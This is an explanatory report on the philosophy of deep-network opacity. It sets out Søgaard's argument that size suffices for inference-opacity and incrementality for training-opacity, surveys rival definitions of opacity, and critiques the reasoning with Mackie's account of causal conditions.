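# Which properties of deep neural networks are sufficient to make them opaque

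## Deep neural networks and the properties blamed for their opacity

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, into another, such as the probability that the X-ray shows a tumour. Engineers choose the layout of the units, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The engineers do not write the rule that connects the two lists. Today's chatbots and image classifiers use such networks, and scientists use them to screen for anthrax spores and monitor earthquakes in cities.

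Philosophers and computer scientists often call deep neural networks opaque, meaning roughly that even experts cannot say why a network gives the outputs it gives, or how training produced the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every number and repeat every multiplication, so some property of the network must make it hard to understand even with all the numbers available. Writers have blamed several different properties. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Anders Søgaard asked which of them would make a model opaque on their own. He concluded that size is enough to make a model's predictions opaque, and that step-by-step training is enough to make it opaque how the model came about.

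### Units, layers and a network small enough to work by hand

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

output = f(z)

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted inputs and the bias add up to z = 0.87. The unit then applies the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and outputs 0.70. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a simpler and very common activation function. It is defined as f(z) = max(0, z), so it keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

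In the simplest kind of network, every unit in a layer receives the outputs of all the units in the layer below, and no outputs go back to earlier layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a "deep" network has many of them. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Their number grows quickly as layers get larger. For example, a layer of 1,000 units that receives outputs from another 1,000 has a million weights and 1,000 biases. Older spam filters had hundreds or thousands of parameters, according to Søgaard, while large language models have tens or hundreds of billions.

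One reason to use layers is that a single unit cannot compute some simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR, a function of two inputs, each either 0 or 1, whose value is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. If a unit outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, then outputting 0 for the inputs (0, 0) requires b ≤ 0. Outputting 1 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1) requires w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding these two inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit therefore also outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the right answer is 0.

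Two hidden units solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin take the solution from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and a bias (of zero) at the output. A reader can see how it works with a little effort. For these input pairs, h1 is the number of 1s, h2 is positive only when both values are 1, and the output subtracts enough to cancel the count in that case. The hidden layer also gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of values, so a single weighted sum can separate them from the other two input pairs.

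The activation function is essential here. Without the max, the formula reduces to (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), or 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 instead of 0 for the inputs (0, 0). WPI's *CS453X 2018 Lecture19* (2018), a set of university course slides, shows that a stack of layers of any size can do no more than one layer if it has no activation functions, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

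### How training sets the weights

Nobody sets the weights of a real network by hand. Training starts from small random weights and a collection of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's output falls from the right answer. One common choice is the squared difference between the two. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight, Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

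new wi = old wi − ε · (rate of change of the loss with respect to wi)

The number ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The XOR network illustrates the rule. Suppose its hidden layer is already correct and stays fixed, and the output weights are 1 for h1, which is correct, and −1 for h2, which should be −2. The example (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is 1 when it should be 0. With squared loss, the rate of change of the loss with respect to each output weight is twice the error times the value of its hidden unit, which is 4 for the weight on h1 and 2 for the weight on h2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to 0.6 and −1.2. The network now outputs exactly 0 for (1, 1), but the step has made the weight on h1 wrong, and the output for (0, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.6. A further step on (0, 1) raises the weight on h1 to 0.68.

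The result differs if the two examples come in the opposite order. The network's initial output for (0, 1) is correct, so that step changes nothing, and the step on (1, 1) leaves the weights at 0.6 and −1.2. In the original order, the first weight ended at 0.68.

The calculation is longer for weights in earlier layers, because they affect the loss only through the layers above them. The backpropagation algorithm starts from the loss and works back layer by layer, multiplying rates of change as it goes (the chain rule of calculus). In practice, each step usually averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, and training may pass over the whole collection several times. Stein and Raidl stress that each weight's step depends on the current values of potentially all the other weights, and that each step changes the gradient for the next.

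Training ends when the engineers fix the parameters. Running the model afterwards is called inference. The layers compute an output from each new input, and the weights do not change. One can therefore ask why a finished model gives a certain output for a certain input, and also how its weights came to have their values. A good answer to one question need not help with the other. For example, the nine numbers in the XOR network above are easy to follow whether a person chose them or a million training steps produced them.

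### Two simple models for comparison

Models that people already understand make it easier to find out what a property does. Søgaard uses two, both much older in style than deep networks.

A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions that an algorithm derives from data. Søgaard's tree sorts coloured objects into class 1 and class 0:

- If the object is red: cylinders go to class 1, boxes to class 0.
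- If the object is blue: cylinders go to class 0, boxes to class 1.

Anyone can apply this rule in their head and say why a blue box ends up in class 1. The learning algorithm splits the training data by one attribute after another, using statistics of the whole dataset, so the order of the examples makes no difference. For most small trees, a person could do the calculation with pencil and paper. If x1 = 1 means "red" and x2 = 1 means "box", the tree outputs 1 when exactly one of the two holds, which is the same function the nine-parameter network computes. One function can thus be expressed as a flowchart in plain words or as weights and thresholds.

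Søgaard's other model is a Naive Bayes classifier, which works with probabilities. It starts from the prior probability of each class and multiplies it by the likelihood of each feature given that class. The "naive" part is the assumption that the features are independent of each other once the class is given. Søgaard's example uses only shape. The numbers below adapt it, because the likelihoods in his paper do not sum to one for class 0:

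- prior probability of class 1: 0.5
- P(box | 1) = 0.9 and P(cylinder | 1) = 0.1
- P(box | 0) = 0.5 and P(cylinder | 0) = 0.5

For a box, class 1 scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and class 0 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of class 1 is 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. For a cylinder, the scores are 0.05 and 0.25, so the probability of class 1 is about 17%. The classifier therefore puts boxes in class 1 and cylinders in class 0, for the simple reason that boxes are more common in class 1 than in class 0.

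Training the classifier only requires counting. If nine of the ten training objects in class 1 are boxes, then P(box | 1) is 0.9, and the order of the objects doesn't matter. Each extra feature adds another likelihood to the product or, after taking logarithms, another term to a sum. Because the classifier is a weighted sum, it cannot express the tree's rule, in which the effect of being red depends on the shape.

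### The candidate properties

Søgaard lists five properties that nearly all deep networks share and cites authors who blame each one for opacity. A sixth, distributed representation, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

- Size is the number of a model's parameters. Shrestha, Krishna and von Krogh (2021) blame the "millions of neurons" in a network.
- Continuity means that a model passes on real-valued quantities and not only discrete symbols. Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2021) point the finger at it indirectly, by crediting discrete representations with being easy to interpret.
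- Non-linearity means that the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Joneidy and Ayadurai (2021) are among those who say that a network's non-linear structure makes it opaque.
- Instrumentality is the reliance on internal parameters to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) object that networks do not work in accordance with the way humans assign meaning to the world.
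- In a distributed representation, many units together carry one feature, and one unit takes part in carrying many. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys places opacity in the representations themselves, as both distributed and implicit. "Implicit" means that finding out what a representation refers to takes further inferences, and often nobody knows how to make them.
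- Incrementality means that training updates the parameters step by step, on small batches of data in some order. Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018) call learning algorithms "even more opaque" because their weights change with each additional data point.

Authors often blame several of these properties at once. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" that most researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, adopt without stating it. On this view, opacity is a by-product of a system's inner complexity and its "sub-symbolic" nature, meaning that it does not compute with symbols that stand for things a person could name. "Sub-symbolic" could refer to continuity, instrumentality or distributed representation, and a remedy for one might do nothing about the others. Some definitions of deep learning include more than one of these properties. Princeton's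 *Introduction to Deep Learning* quotes the computer scientist Chris Manning, who defines it as the use of large multi-layer networks that compute with continuous representations. If every deep network is both large and continuous, studying deep networks alone cannot show which of the two properties makes them opaque. The small tree and the small classifier are useful because the tree is non-linear and the classifier computes with continuous probabilities, yet both are tiny.

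Stein and Raidl divide up training more finely, naming three sources of opacity in the learning process: its sensitivity to how researchers draw the initial weights, the feedback between individual weights and the gradient, and its sensitivity to the training data. They think that removing these would fundamentally change how such models learn, so some opacity may be permanent.

Engineers who want a more transparent network need to know which property makes it opaque so that they can decide what to change. Binarisation, for example, replaces continuous values in a network with values that can take only two levels. This should make the network more transparent if continuity causes opacity. If it does not, as Søgaard argues, an expert who could not explain a network with a billion continuous weights still cannot explain it with a billion two-valued weights. Changing the wrong property can also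 introduce errors. Removing the non-linearity from the XOR network left a formula that anyone can read, 2 − x1 − x2, but it gives the wrong answer for (0, 0).

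## Kinds of opacity

Philosophers and computer scientists have given the word "opaque" well over a dozen meanings. Some concern the calculation inside a network, and others concern its training, its data, the company that owns it or the world it makes predictions about. A property that is sufficient to make a network opaque in one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

Nearly all of these meanings apply to Deep Patient, a medical network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published in 2016. It turns a patient's medical records into a more abstract numerical description, from which doctors could predict future illnesses. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, reports that the researchers trained it on over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on a subset of 76,214. It was more accurate than competing models and did well on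 schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Yet Joel Dudley, who helped build it, said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

Suppose Deep Patient predicts that a woman has a high risk of schizophrenia. She, her doctor and Dudley's team might all ask why, and may want different answers.

### Knowing the elements and understanding the outcome

Most definitions go back to Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process at that time. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters for what the person wants to learn from the process. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and it can go away when that person learns more.

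Humphreys also defined a stronger form, in which a process is essentially opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Someone who read one parameter per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to read a billion, and would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end. If every parameter is relevant, a network of that size is essentially opaque to humans, though perhaps not to a being with a better memory. But it is not at all clear that every parameter is relevant, and Humphreys' definition does not settle the question. If a few patterns in the weights account for everything a doctor wants to know, she could ignore the rest.

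One way to choose a definition of opacity is to look at what people want to justify. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) favours Durán and Formanek's (2018) definition, on which a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. Müller points out that an applicant who asks why a computer rejected her for a credit card wants reasons and not only causes. A printout of every multiplication would give her the causes, but no reason why she shouldn't have a card.

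In 2021 the philosopher Claus Beisbart proposed defining opacity as the difficulty of knowing and understanding why a method's outcomes arise. This definition does not need a list of relevant elements. Difficulty comes in degrees, so one network can be more opaque than another. Including understanding as well as knowledge seems right. Someone could memorise the nine parameters of the XOR network without seeing why it outputs 0 for (1, 1), and the experts who complain about large networks often have all the weights already.

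### Who cannot understand the system, and what they want it for

Jenna Burrell (2016) sorted opacity by where it comes from, and named three sources:

- Secrecy: a company or a state keeps the system hidden on purpose.
- Illiteracy: most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics.
- Mismatch of scale: the system optimises over a huge number of dimensions, which does not fit the way humans reason and interpret things.

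Only the mismatch of scale depends on the kind of model. The two-question decision tree for coloured objects would be opaque to everyone outside the company that owned it if the company kept it secret, and to anyone who couldn't read the language it was written in.

Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and he distinguishes three kinds according to who knows, or could know, how the system reached its output. Under shallow opacity, the people affected do not know, although the institution that runs the system could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, the experts cannot know, even with the best methods and under ideal conditions.

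The line between standard and deep opacity is a bit blurry, because Müller also describes standard opacity as a matter of what experts can know "even after research". The difference is clearer in his examples, where standard opacity concerns a trained model and deep opacity mostly concerns data. An example of deep opacity is not knowing whether anyone could identify a patient from supposedly anonymous records. The answer depends on which other datasets someone might combine with the records and on methods that nobody has invented yet. If experts cannot tell whether she is identifiable, the patient cannot give informed consent to the use of her data. This kind of opacity does not require a neural network and can arise even with a spreadsheet.

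The purpose of a model also matters. In 1950 the economist Bill Phillips described a hydraulic model of a national economy, in which water flowing through tubes and valves stood for flows of money. He built the machine so that people could see what its parts represented and learn about the economy from them. Nobody designed the weights in Deep Patient to stand for anything in a patient. This may not matter to a hospital that only wants to know whom to invite for a check-up, but it is a serious obstacle for a researcher who wants to learn how schizophrenia develops. Even a full account of the network's arithmetic might not remove that obstacle, because she would still need to know how the numbers relate to the illness.

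One could conclude from such comparisons that transparency depends mainly on a model's purpose and much less on its computational properties. This seems right as a warning against calling a network opaque without saying for what purpose, but a property of the network can still determine whether a particular person can answer a particular question.

### The calculation, the rules and the training

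Other authors ask which part of a system people fail to understand. Zachary Lipton (2016) describes three forms of transparency:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation, from input to output, in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning algorithm, for example because they can prove that it will arrive at a single best solution.

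A model can be opaque in some of these ways but not others. A Naive Bayes classifier with a million features would take far too long to work through by hand, but each of its likelihoods has a plain meaning, and its learning algorithm, counting, is easy to understand. Whether it counts as opaque therefore depends a lot on the definition.

Kathleen Creel (2020) uses the term "algorithmic transparency" differently, to mean knowing the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code, or in a deep network the weights, carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that deep networks lack the first two kinds of transparency, because nobody can identify the high-level rules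 or tell whether and how the weights implement them. He adds that the mathematical details are fully open to inspection, so people can see every number in a network without understanding how it works at the higher levels.

Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity from what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns what it has learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. People can investigate one without the other. Particle physicists, for example, have removed information about a single quantity, such as a particle's mass, from a network's data to see how much its performance drops. They can infer from a drop that the network relied on the mass, but not how training led it to do so.

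Søgaard's two definitions are similar to Boge's, although he calls the relation a loose one:

- A network is inference-opaque when expert humans cannot, on inspection, explain why in general a given input x leads it to the output y.
- A network is training-opaque when expert humans cannot, on inspection, say how in general its parameters resulted from its training data.

He doubts that inference-opacity is the same as what-opacity, because Boge claims that only deep networks are what-opaque, but people also commonly call several older kinds of model inference-opaque.

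Because these definitions include the phrase "in general", an expert who can explain one patient's risk score, but not how the network treats patients overall, has not made it inference-transparent. The phrase "on inspection" is vague. Researchers who study networks rarely just look at the weights. They run experiments, such as switching off some units and recording what changes. If these experiments don't count as inspection, a network would remain inference-opaque even after they had revealed exactly how it worked. It seems more sensible to count them, but then a network can stop being opaque when researchers find better methods, much as in Humphreys' definition.

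In the case of the woman with the high risk score, the kinds of opacity correspond to different gaps in someone's knowledge:

| Kind of opacity | What someone cannot find out or do |
|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell), shallow opacity (Müller) | The patient cannot find out how the hospital scored her, although the hospital could |
| Illiteracy (Burrell) | The doctor has the code but cannot read it |
| Lack of simulatability (Lipton) | Nobody can work through the calculation from her records to her score |
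| Lack of decomposability (Lipton) | Nobody can say what a given weight means |
| Lack of algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | The builders cannot prove where the learning algorithm will end up |
| Algorithmic opacity (Creel) | The builders do not know what rules the network follows when it scores patients |
| Structural opacity (Creel) | They do not know how the weights carry out those rules |
| Run opacity (Creel) | They do not know whether a hardware fault changed her score |
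| What-opacity (Boge) | They do not know which patterns in medical records the predictions depend on |
| How-opacity (Boge) | They do not know how training changed the network's function |
| Deep opacity (Müller) | Nobody can know what her records might reveal under future methods |
| Inference-opacity (Søgaard) | Experts cannot say why, in general, records like hers lead to high scores |
| Training-opacity (Søgaard) | Experts cannot say how 700,000 patients' records led to these weights |

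### Understanding the network and understanding the illness

Her doctor may care little about this and want only to understand schizophrenia better. Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a network they do not understand very well.

Her argument starts with a much simpler model. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated merely because people prefer to have some neighbours like themselves. In his model, two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. Someone can use the model to understand segregation without following each coin or knowing which programming language people later used for it, but they need evidence that real people move house for this reason. Without that evidence, the model shows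 how segregation could arise, but not why any actual city is segregated. According to Sullivan, researchers found only limited evidence of this kind, and not until the early 1990s, many years after Schelling introduced the model.

Sullivan calls the missing element link uncertainty, which she defines as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon. She then compares three deep networks that she considers equally black-boxed:

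- A network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs has low link uncertainty. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, and they decide whether to do a biopsy partly on that basis.
- Deep Patient is in the middle. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its builders suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not separate the ill from the healthy. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
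- A network by Wang and Kosinski (2018) that guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has very high link uncertainty. Shown one gay and one straight person, with five photographs of each, it told them apart in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for such pictures.

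The three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan concludes that opacity is not what limits understanding. If she is right, no internal property of a network is sufficient for opacity about the world. The melanoma network is deep like the others, yet doctors can learn about moles from it. A clinical study could also reduce Deep Patient's link uncertainty without changing the network's weights.

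The comparison varies the evidence while holding the opacity fixed, so it shows that evidence matters but does not obviously show that opacity doesn't. Gathering the evidence also takes some knowledge of the network. People could object to the face network's reliance on grooming only because someone had found out which features it used. Sullivan grants that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs can understand very little through it. But she thinks that builders of deep networks know more, because they know how training works and can use rough tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most for the output.

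Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is less optimistic. He considers a scientist who trains a network, uses it to predict that something is the case, and knows little else about it, and he asks whether she understands why it is the case. On his account, she needs an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the prediction and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be largely correct, and she must accept it, have good reasons to, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened under other conditions.

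A network does provide an argument of sorts, which Beisbart reconstructs roughly like this:

1. The input describes the situation correctly.
2. The world behaves in accordance with the function f that the network computes.
3. Therefore, the output is correct.

Nobody knows whether step 2 contains a law or a cause. Weyn and colleagues (2021) trained networks that predicted the weather only slightly worse than a leading conventional model, with almost no scientific knowledge about the weather built in. A conventional simulation contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, because scientists put them there. The networks might contain something comparable, or they might just use correlations. Unless the scientist finds out which, she has no explanation to accept or reason with. In one study, researchers did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained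 on the orbits of planets, but Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out" because they had built two of Newton's other laws into the network.

He therefore thinks that reducing link uncertainty is not enough, because strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations still leaves the scientist without an explanation. Scientists lack an informative description of what the network does with its information about the world. He does not think the problem is opacity in Humphreys' sense, since scientists can know that a simulation contains the right laws even when it has far too many steps for anyone to check.

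Beisbart's view contradicts Sullivan's less than it may seem to, because Beisbart allows that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) did this with a climate model based on machine learning, though not a deep network. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human influence on the climate. They did not need to know much about the model's inner workings, but the method works only if no other important cause changes along with the input.

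On Beisbart's account, a network's internal properties matter indirectly. A property that prevents experts from describing what a network does also prevents them from finding an explanation inside it, but it does not prevent them from learning about the world in other ways. Conversely, a transparent model may teach doctors very little. A two-question decision tree that predicted diabetes from the number of past blood tests would be easy to follow, but doctors would mostly learn from it who gets tested.

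### The kinds that could depend on the network itself

It makes most sense to ask whether a property of the network is sufficient for inference-opacity and training-opacity, because the other kinds depend at least partly on things outside the network. Secrecy, illiteracy and shallow opacity depend on the owner or the observer, and can affect even the smallest decision tree. Run opacity depends on the machine as well as the model. Deep opacity depends on other data and future methods, and link uncertainty depends on evidence from outside the network.

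This report excludes Lipton's first two terms, simulatability and decomposability, for a different reason. A model that nobody can work through in a reasonable time is more or less a model that is too large, so size would be sufficient almost by definition. Similarly, a model whose parameters have no assigned meaning fails to be decomposable nearly by definition. The definition of inference-opacity does not settle whether either property is sufficient for it.

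The remaining kinds overlap heavily with Søgaard's two. Creel's algorithmic and structural opacity and Boge's what-opacity are close to inference-opacity. How-opacity, Lipton's lack of algorithmic transparency, and Stein and Raidl's learning opacity are close to training-opacity, though learning opacity also covers a lack of understanding of the phenomena that appear during training. Both of Søgaard's kinds concern an expert who has the weights, the code and the training data, so any remaining opacity cannot come from a lack of access or skill.

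## What it means for a property to be sufficient

One thing is sufficient for another if the first guarantees the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Penelope, who remembers giving a lecture. The fact that she remembers it is sufficient for inferring that the lecture took place in the past. The lecture must be in the past for her to remember it, so that is a necessary condition, but it isn't sufficient, because she may have forgotten the lecture.

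In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) reads the general claim "S is sufficient for T in the field F" as "all F that are S are T". The field is the range of cases under discussion. If the field is machine-learning models, the claim that size is sufficient for inference-opacity means that every large model is inference-opaque. One large model that experts can explain would make the claim false, but a small model that they cannot explain would not affect it.

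The answer to a causal question depends on the choice of field. Mackie considers a man with skin cancer. If someone asks why he has it now and did not have it before, a dose of radiation may be the answer. If they ask why he has it and other men exposed to the same radiation do not, the dose can't be the answer, because all of them received it. Nearly all deep networks share the properties that people blame for opacity, so Søgaard's test uses a wider field, which includes small decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers.

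### Adding a property instead of removing it

Søgaard rejects the idea that we can find the source of a network's opacity by removing a property and seeing whether the network becomes transparent, because this test assumes that opacity has only one source. He compares a network to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. If an editor shortens the sentences, the book is still hard to read because of its topic, but this doesn't show that the long sentences were harmless.

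Søgaard therefore works in the opposite direction. He takes a model that people already understand, adds the property "in the most natural way", and asks whether the result is opaque. If it is, he counts the property as sufficient and calls it a source of opacity. To test size, for example, he imagines a decision tree or a Naive Bayes classifier with a million or a billion parameters. These are thought experiments, so he argues for each result instead of testing whether experts can understand the enlarged models.

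A reviewer pointed out to Søgaard that his test applies the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. An investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with one where it doesn't, when the two differ in only one relevant respect. Mackie's example is a piece of blue litmus paper that turns red when someone dips it in a liquid. As far as the observer can see, nothing else relevant has changed, so the dipping made it turn red. In Søgaard's test, the small tree corresponds to the dry paper and the enlarged tree to the dipped paper.

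Under Mill's rule for such comparisons, the one circumstance that differs may be only an indispensable part of the cause, which is much weaker than being sufficient.

### The ten verdicts

Søgaard asks of five properties whether they are sufficient for inference-opacity and whether they are sufficient for training-opacity.

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
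|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Non-linearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless there is a convergence guarantee |

A convergence guarantee here means that the learning algorithm will arrive at the same model whatever the order of the training examples.

Søgaard says he has no proof that size is the only property sufficient for inference-opacity, but he suggests a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small models are inference-opaque. The hypothesis implies that size is necessary for inference-opacity, while the verdict in the table is that size is sufficient. Either could be true without the other. For example, a small model that nobody can explain would refute the hypothesis but not the verdict.

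### How a counterexample refutes sufficiency

The argument against continuity, non-linearity and instrumentality has a simple structure:

1. This model has the property.
2. Experts can explain this model.
3. Therefore, not every model with the property is opaque.

The argument is valid, and one transparent model with a property is enough to show that the property is not sufficient for opacity. For continuity and non-linearity, Søgaard doesn't need to modify a model, because Naive Bayes classifiers are already continuous and decision trees are already non-linear. For instrumentality, he imagines a small decision tree with an added node for a compound variable, such as mass as the product of volume and density, and judges that the tree is still transparent.

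Either premise could be false, however. The first is that the small model has the property people blamed, but it may not have that exact property. A decision tree with two yes-or-no questions and a long chain of activation functions are both non-linear, but someone who blames a network's "non-linear structure" may be thinking only of the chain. The tree may then refute only the literal wording of their claim.

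The second premise depends on a judgement about what experts can explain, and Søgaard does not treat such judgements consistently. He writes that "we consider" small Naive Bayes models transparent, and concludes from this that continuity is not sufficient for opacity. But he also expects many machine-learning researchers to say, at first, that a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters is transparent, because they can inspect each parameter separately. He rejects this view, arguing that nobody can keep so many relevant features in short-term memory. He may well be right, but if expert opinion is enough to show that continuity is not sufficient, it should be enough to show the same about size.

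The second premise would be better based on what experts can do with a model than on what they call it. The small models easily meet this stricter standard. Anyone can work through the classifier for boxes and cylinders, explain why it puts a box in class 1, and predict what would happen if the likelihoods changed.

### Why one opaque model does not establish sufficiency

To show that size or incrementality is sufficient, Søgaard needs a different argument:

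1. This small model is transparent.
2. The same model with the property added is opaque.
3. Nothing else relevant has changed.
4. Therefore, the property is sufficient for opacity.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Mackie's best-known example helps explain why. Experts investigate a house fire and conclude that a short circuit caused it. They know that the short circuit was not sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. They also know that it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. They mean that the short circuit was a needed part of a combination of conditions that was sufficient for the fire.

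Mackie calls this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the fire occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else in the combination (flammable material, no sprinkler), and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start. Neither A nor X is sufficient without the other.

Mackie then analyzes a comparison of the kind Mill described, assuming that the effect has a necessary and sufficient condition made up of factors from a limited list. If the effect occurs with A and not without it, while the other factors on the list stay the same, then A is "at least" an INUS condition. A might be sufficient alone, or sufficient only together with factors that were present in both cases. The comparison can't settle which, because it doesn't show that the shared factors are irrelevant.

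An opaque tree with a million parameters therefore shows that size is sufficient together with the tree's other features. Søgaard's case for size is stronger because he starts with two models. The tree for coloured objects is non-linear and works with discrete values, while the Naive Bayes classifier is linear and works with continuous ones. If both become opaque when they grow, neither non-linearity nor continuity is needed for size to make a model opaque. Søgaard doesn't say this explicitly, but it seems to be the best reason for using two models. Size may still be sufficient only in combination with some feature that both enlarged models share.

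An algorithm called ID5R builds a decision tree one example at a time, but it ends up with the same tree regardless of the order of the examples. Søgaard accepts that this kind of incrementality doesn't make training opaque in the relevant way. Incrementality alone is therefore not sufficient for opacity, but Søgaard takes it to be sufficient when combined with the lack of a convergence guarantee.

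Incrementality may not even be a necessary part of this combination. In a footnote, Søgaard attributes the training-opacity of k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters, to its sensitivity to the random starting point. Standard k-means goes through the whole dataset at every step, so it is not incremental. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) likewise attributes training-opacity to the sensitivity of learning algorithms to tiny changes in the training data, including its order. If sensitivity is sufficient, incrementality may just be a common cause of that sensitivity.

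### The most natural way to add a property

The third premise, that nothing else relevant has changed, is hard to satisfy when there are several ways to add a property. Suppose someone enlarges a decision tree by nesting thousands of questions, so that the answer for one object can depend on all of them. Hardly anyone could follow it. A tree that assigns each of 10,000 postcodes to a delivery office is also large, but it works like a directory. An expert can explain that a letter goes to a certain office because the tree lists its postcode under that office.

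Søgaard doesn't discuss trees like this. The claim that size is sufficient covers every large model, so it covers this tree even if there are more natural ways to enlarge one. The two trees also differ in how many conditions affect a single output, which might explain why only one of them is opaque. Mackie describes how investigators can first discover that drinking wine causes intoxication, and later narrow the cause down to the alcohol. Similarly, adding parameters could change several things about a model, only some of which make it opaque.

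Another difficulty is that Søgaard adds the properties in very different amounts. He adds one compound variable to a tree, or considers a chain of two ReLUs, but he multiplies the number of parameters by a million. He anticipates the objection that a chain of a thousand ReLUs would be opaque, and answers that it would be opaque because it is long, which is a matter of size. But the longer chain has more non-linearity as well as more parameters, and without the non-linearity it would reduce to a single weighted sum. So it is not obvious that size alone makes the chain opaque.

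Size is a matter of degree, so the claim must be that every model above some number of parameters is inference-opaque. Søgaard doesn't give that number, although he says that removing 95% of the parameters from a network with a million is clearly not enough, since 50,000 remain. If "large" meant "too large for people to understand", the claim would be true by definition and engineers would learn nothing from it.

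Mackie has a separate account of causes and effects that vary in magnitude. If the effect changes when investigators change one factor and hold the others constant, that factor is at least a partial cause. This account may suit opacity better than a yes-or-no test if Beisbart is right that opacity is a kind of difficulty and comes in degrees. Researchers could then ask how much harder a model becomes to explain with every thousand extra parameters, without deciding where transparency ends.

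Any cut-off also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Søgaard refers to "expert humans" in his definitions and bases his argument about size on the limits of short-term memory. But an expert with a laptop can sort a million likelihoods by their influence on an output and look at the top twenty, which might be enough to explain some outputs but not others. In Mackie's terms, the expert and her tools belong in the description of the field. A property could be sufficient for opacity to people who reason unaided but not to people with good software. Müller distinguishes what analysts do not know from what they cannot possibly know, and better tools could remove only the first kind of ignorance.

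### Sources that are only part of a combination

Many people who blame a property for opacity may not mean that it is sufficient. Mackie notes that eating sweets causes tooth decay, although some people who eat sweets have unusually resistant teeth. Like this one, most everyday causal claims pick out a needed part of a combination, and the speaker often can't list the other parts.

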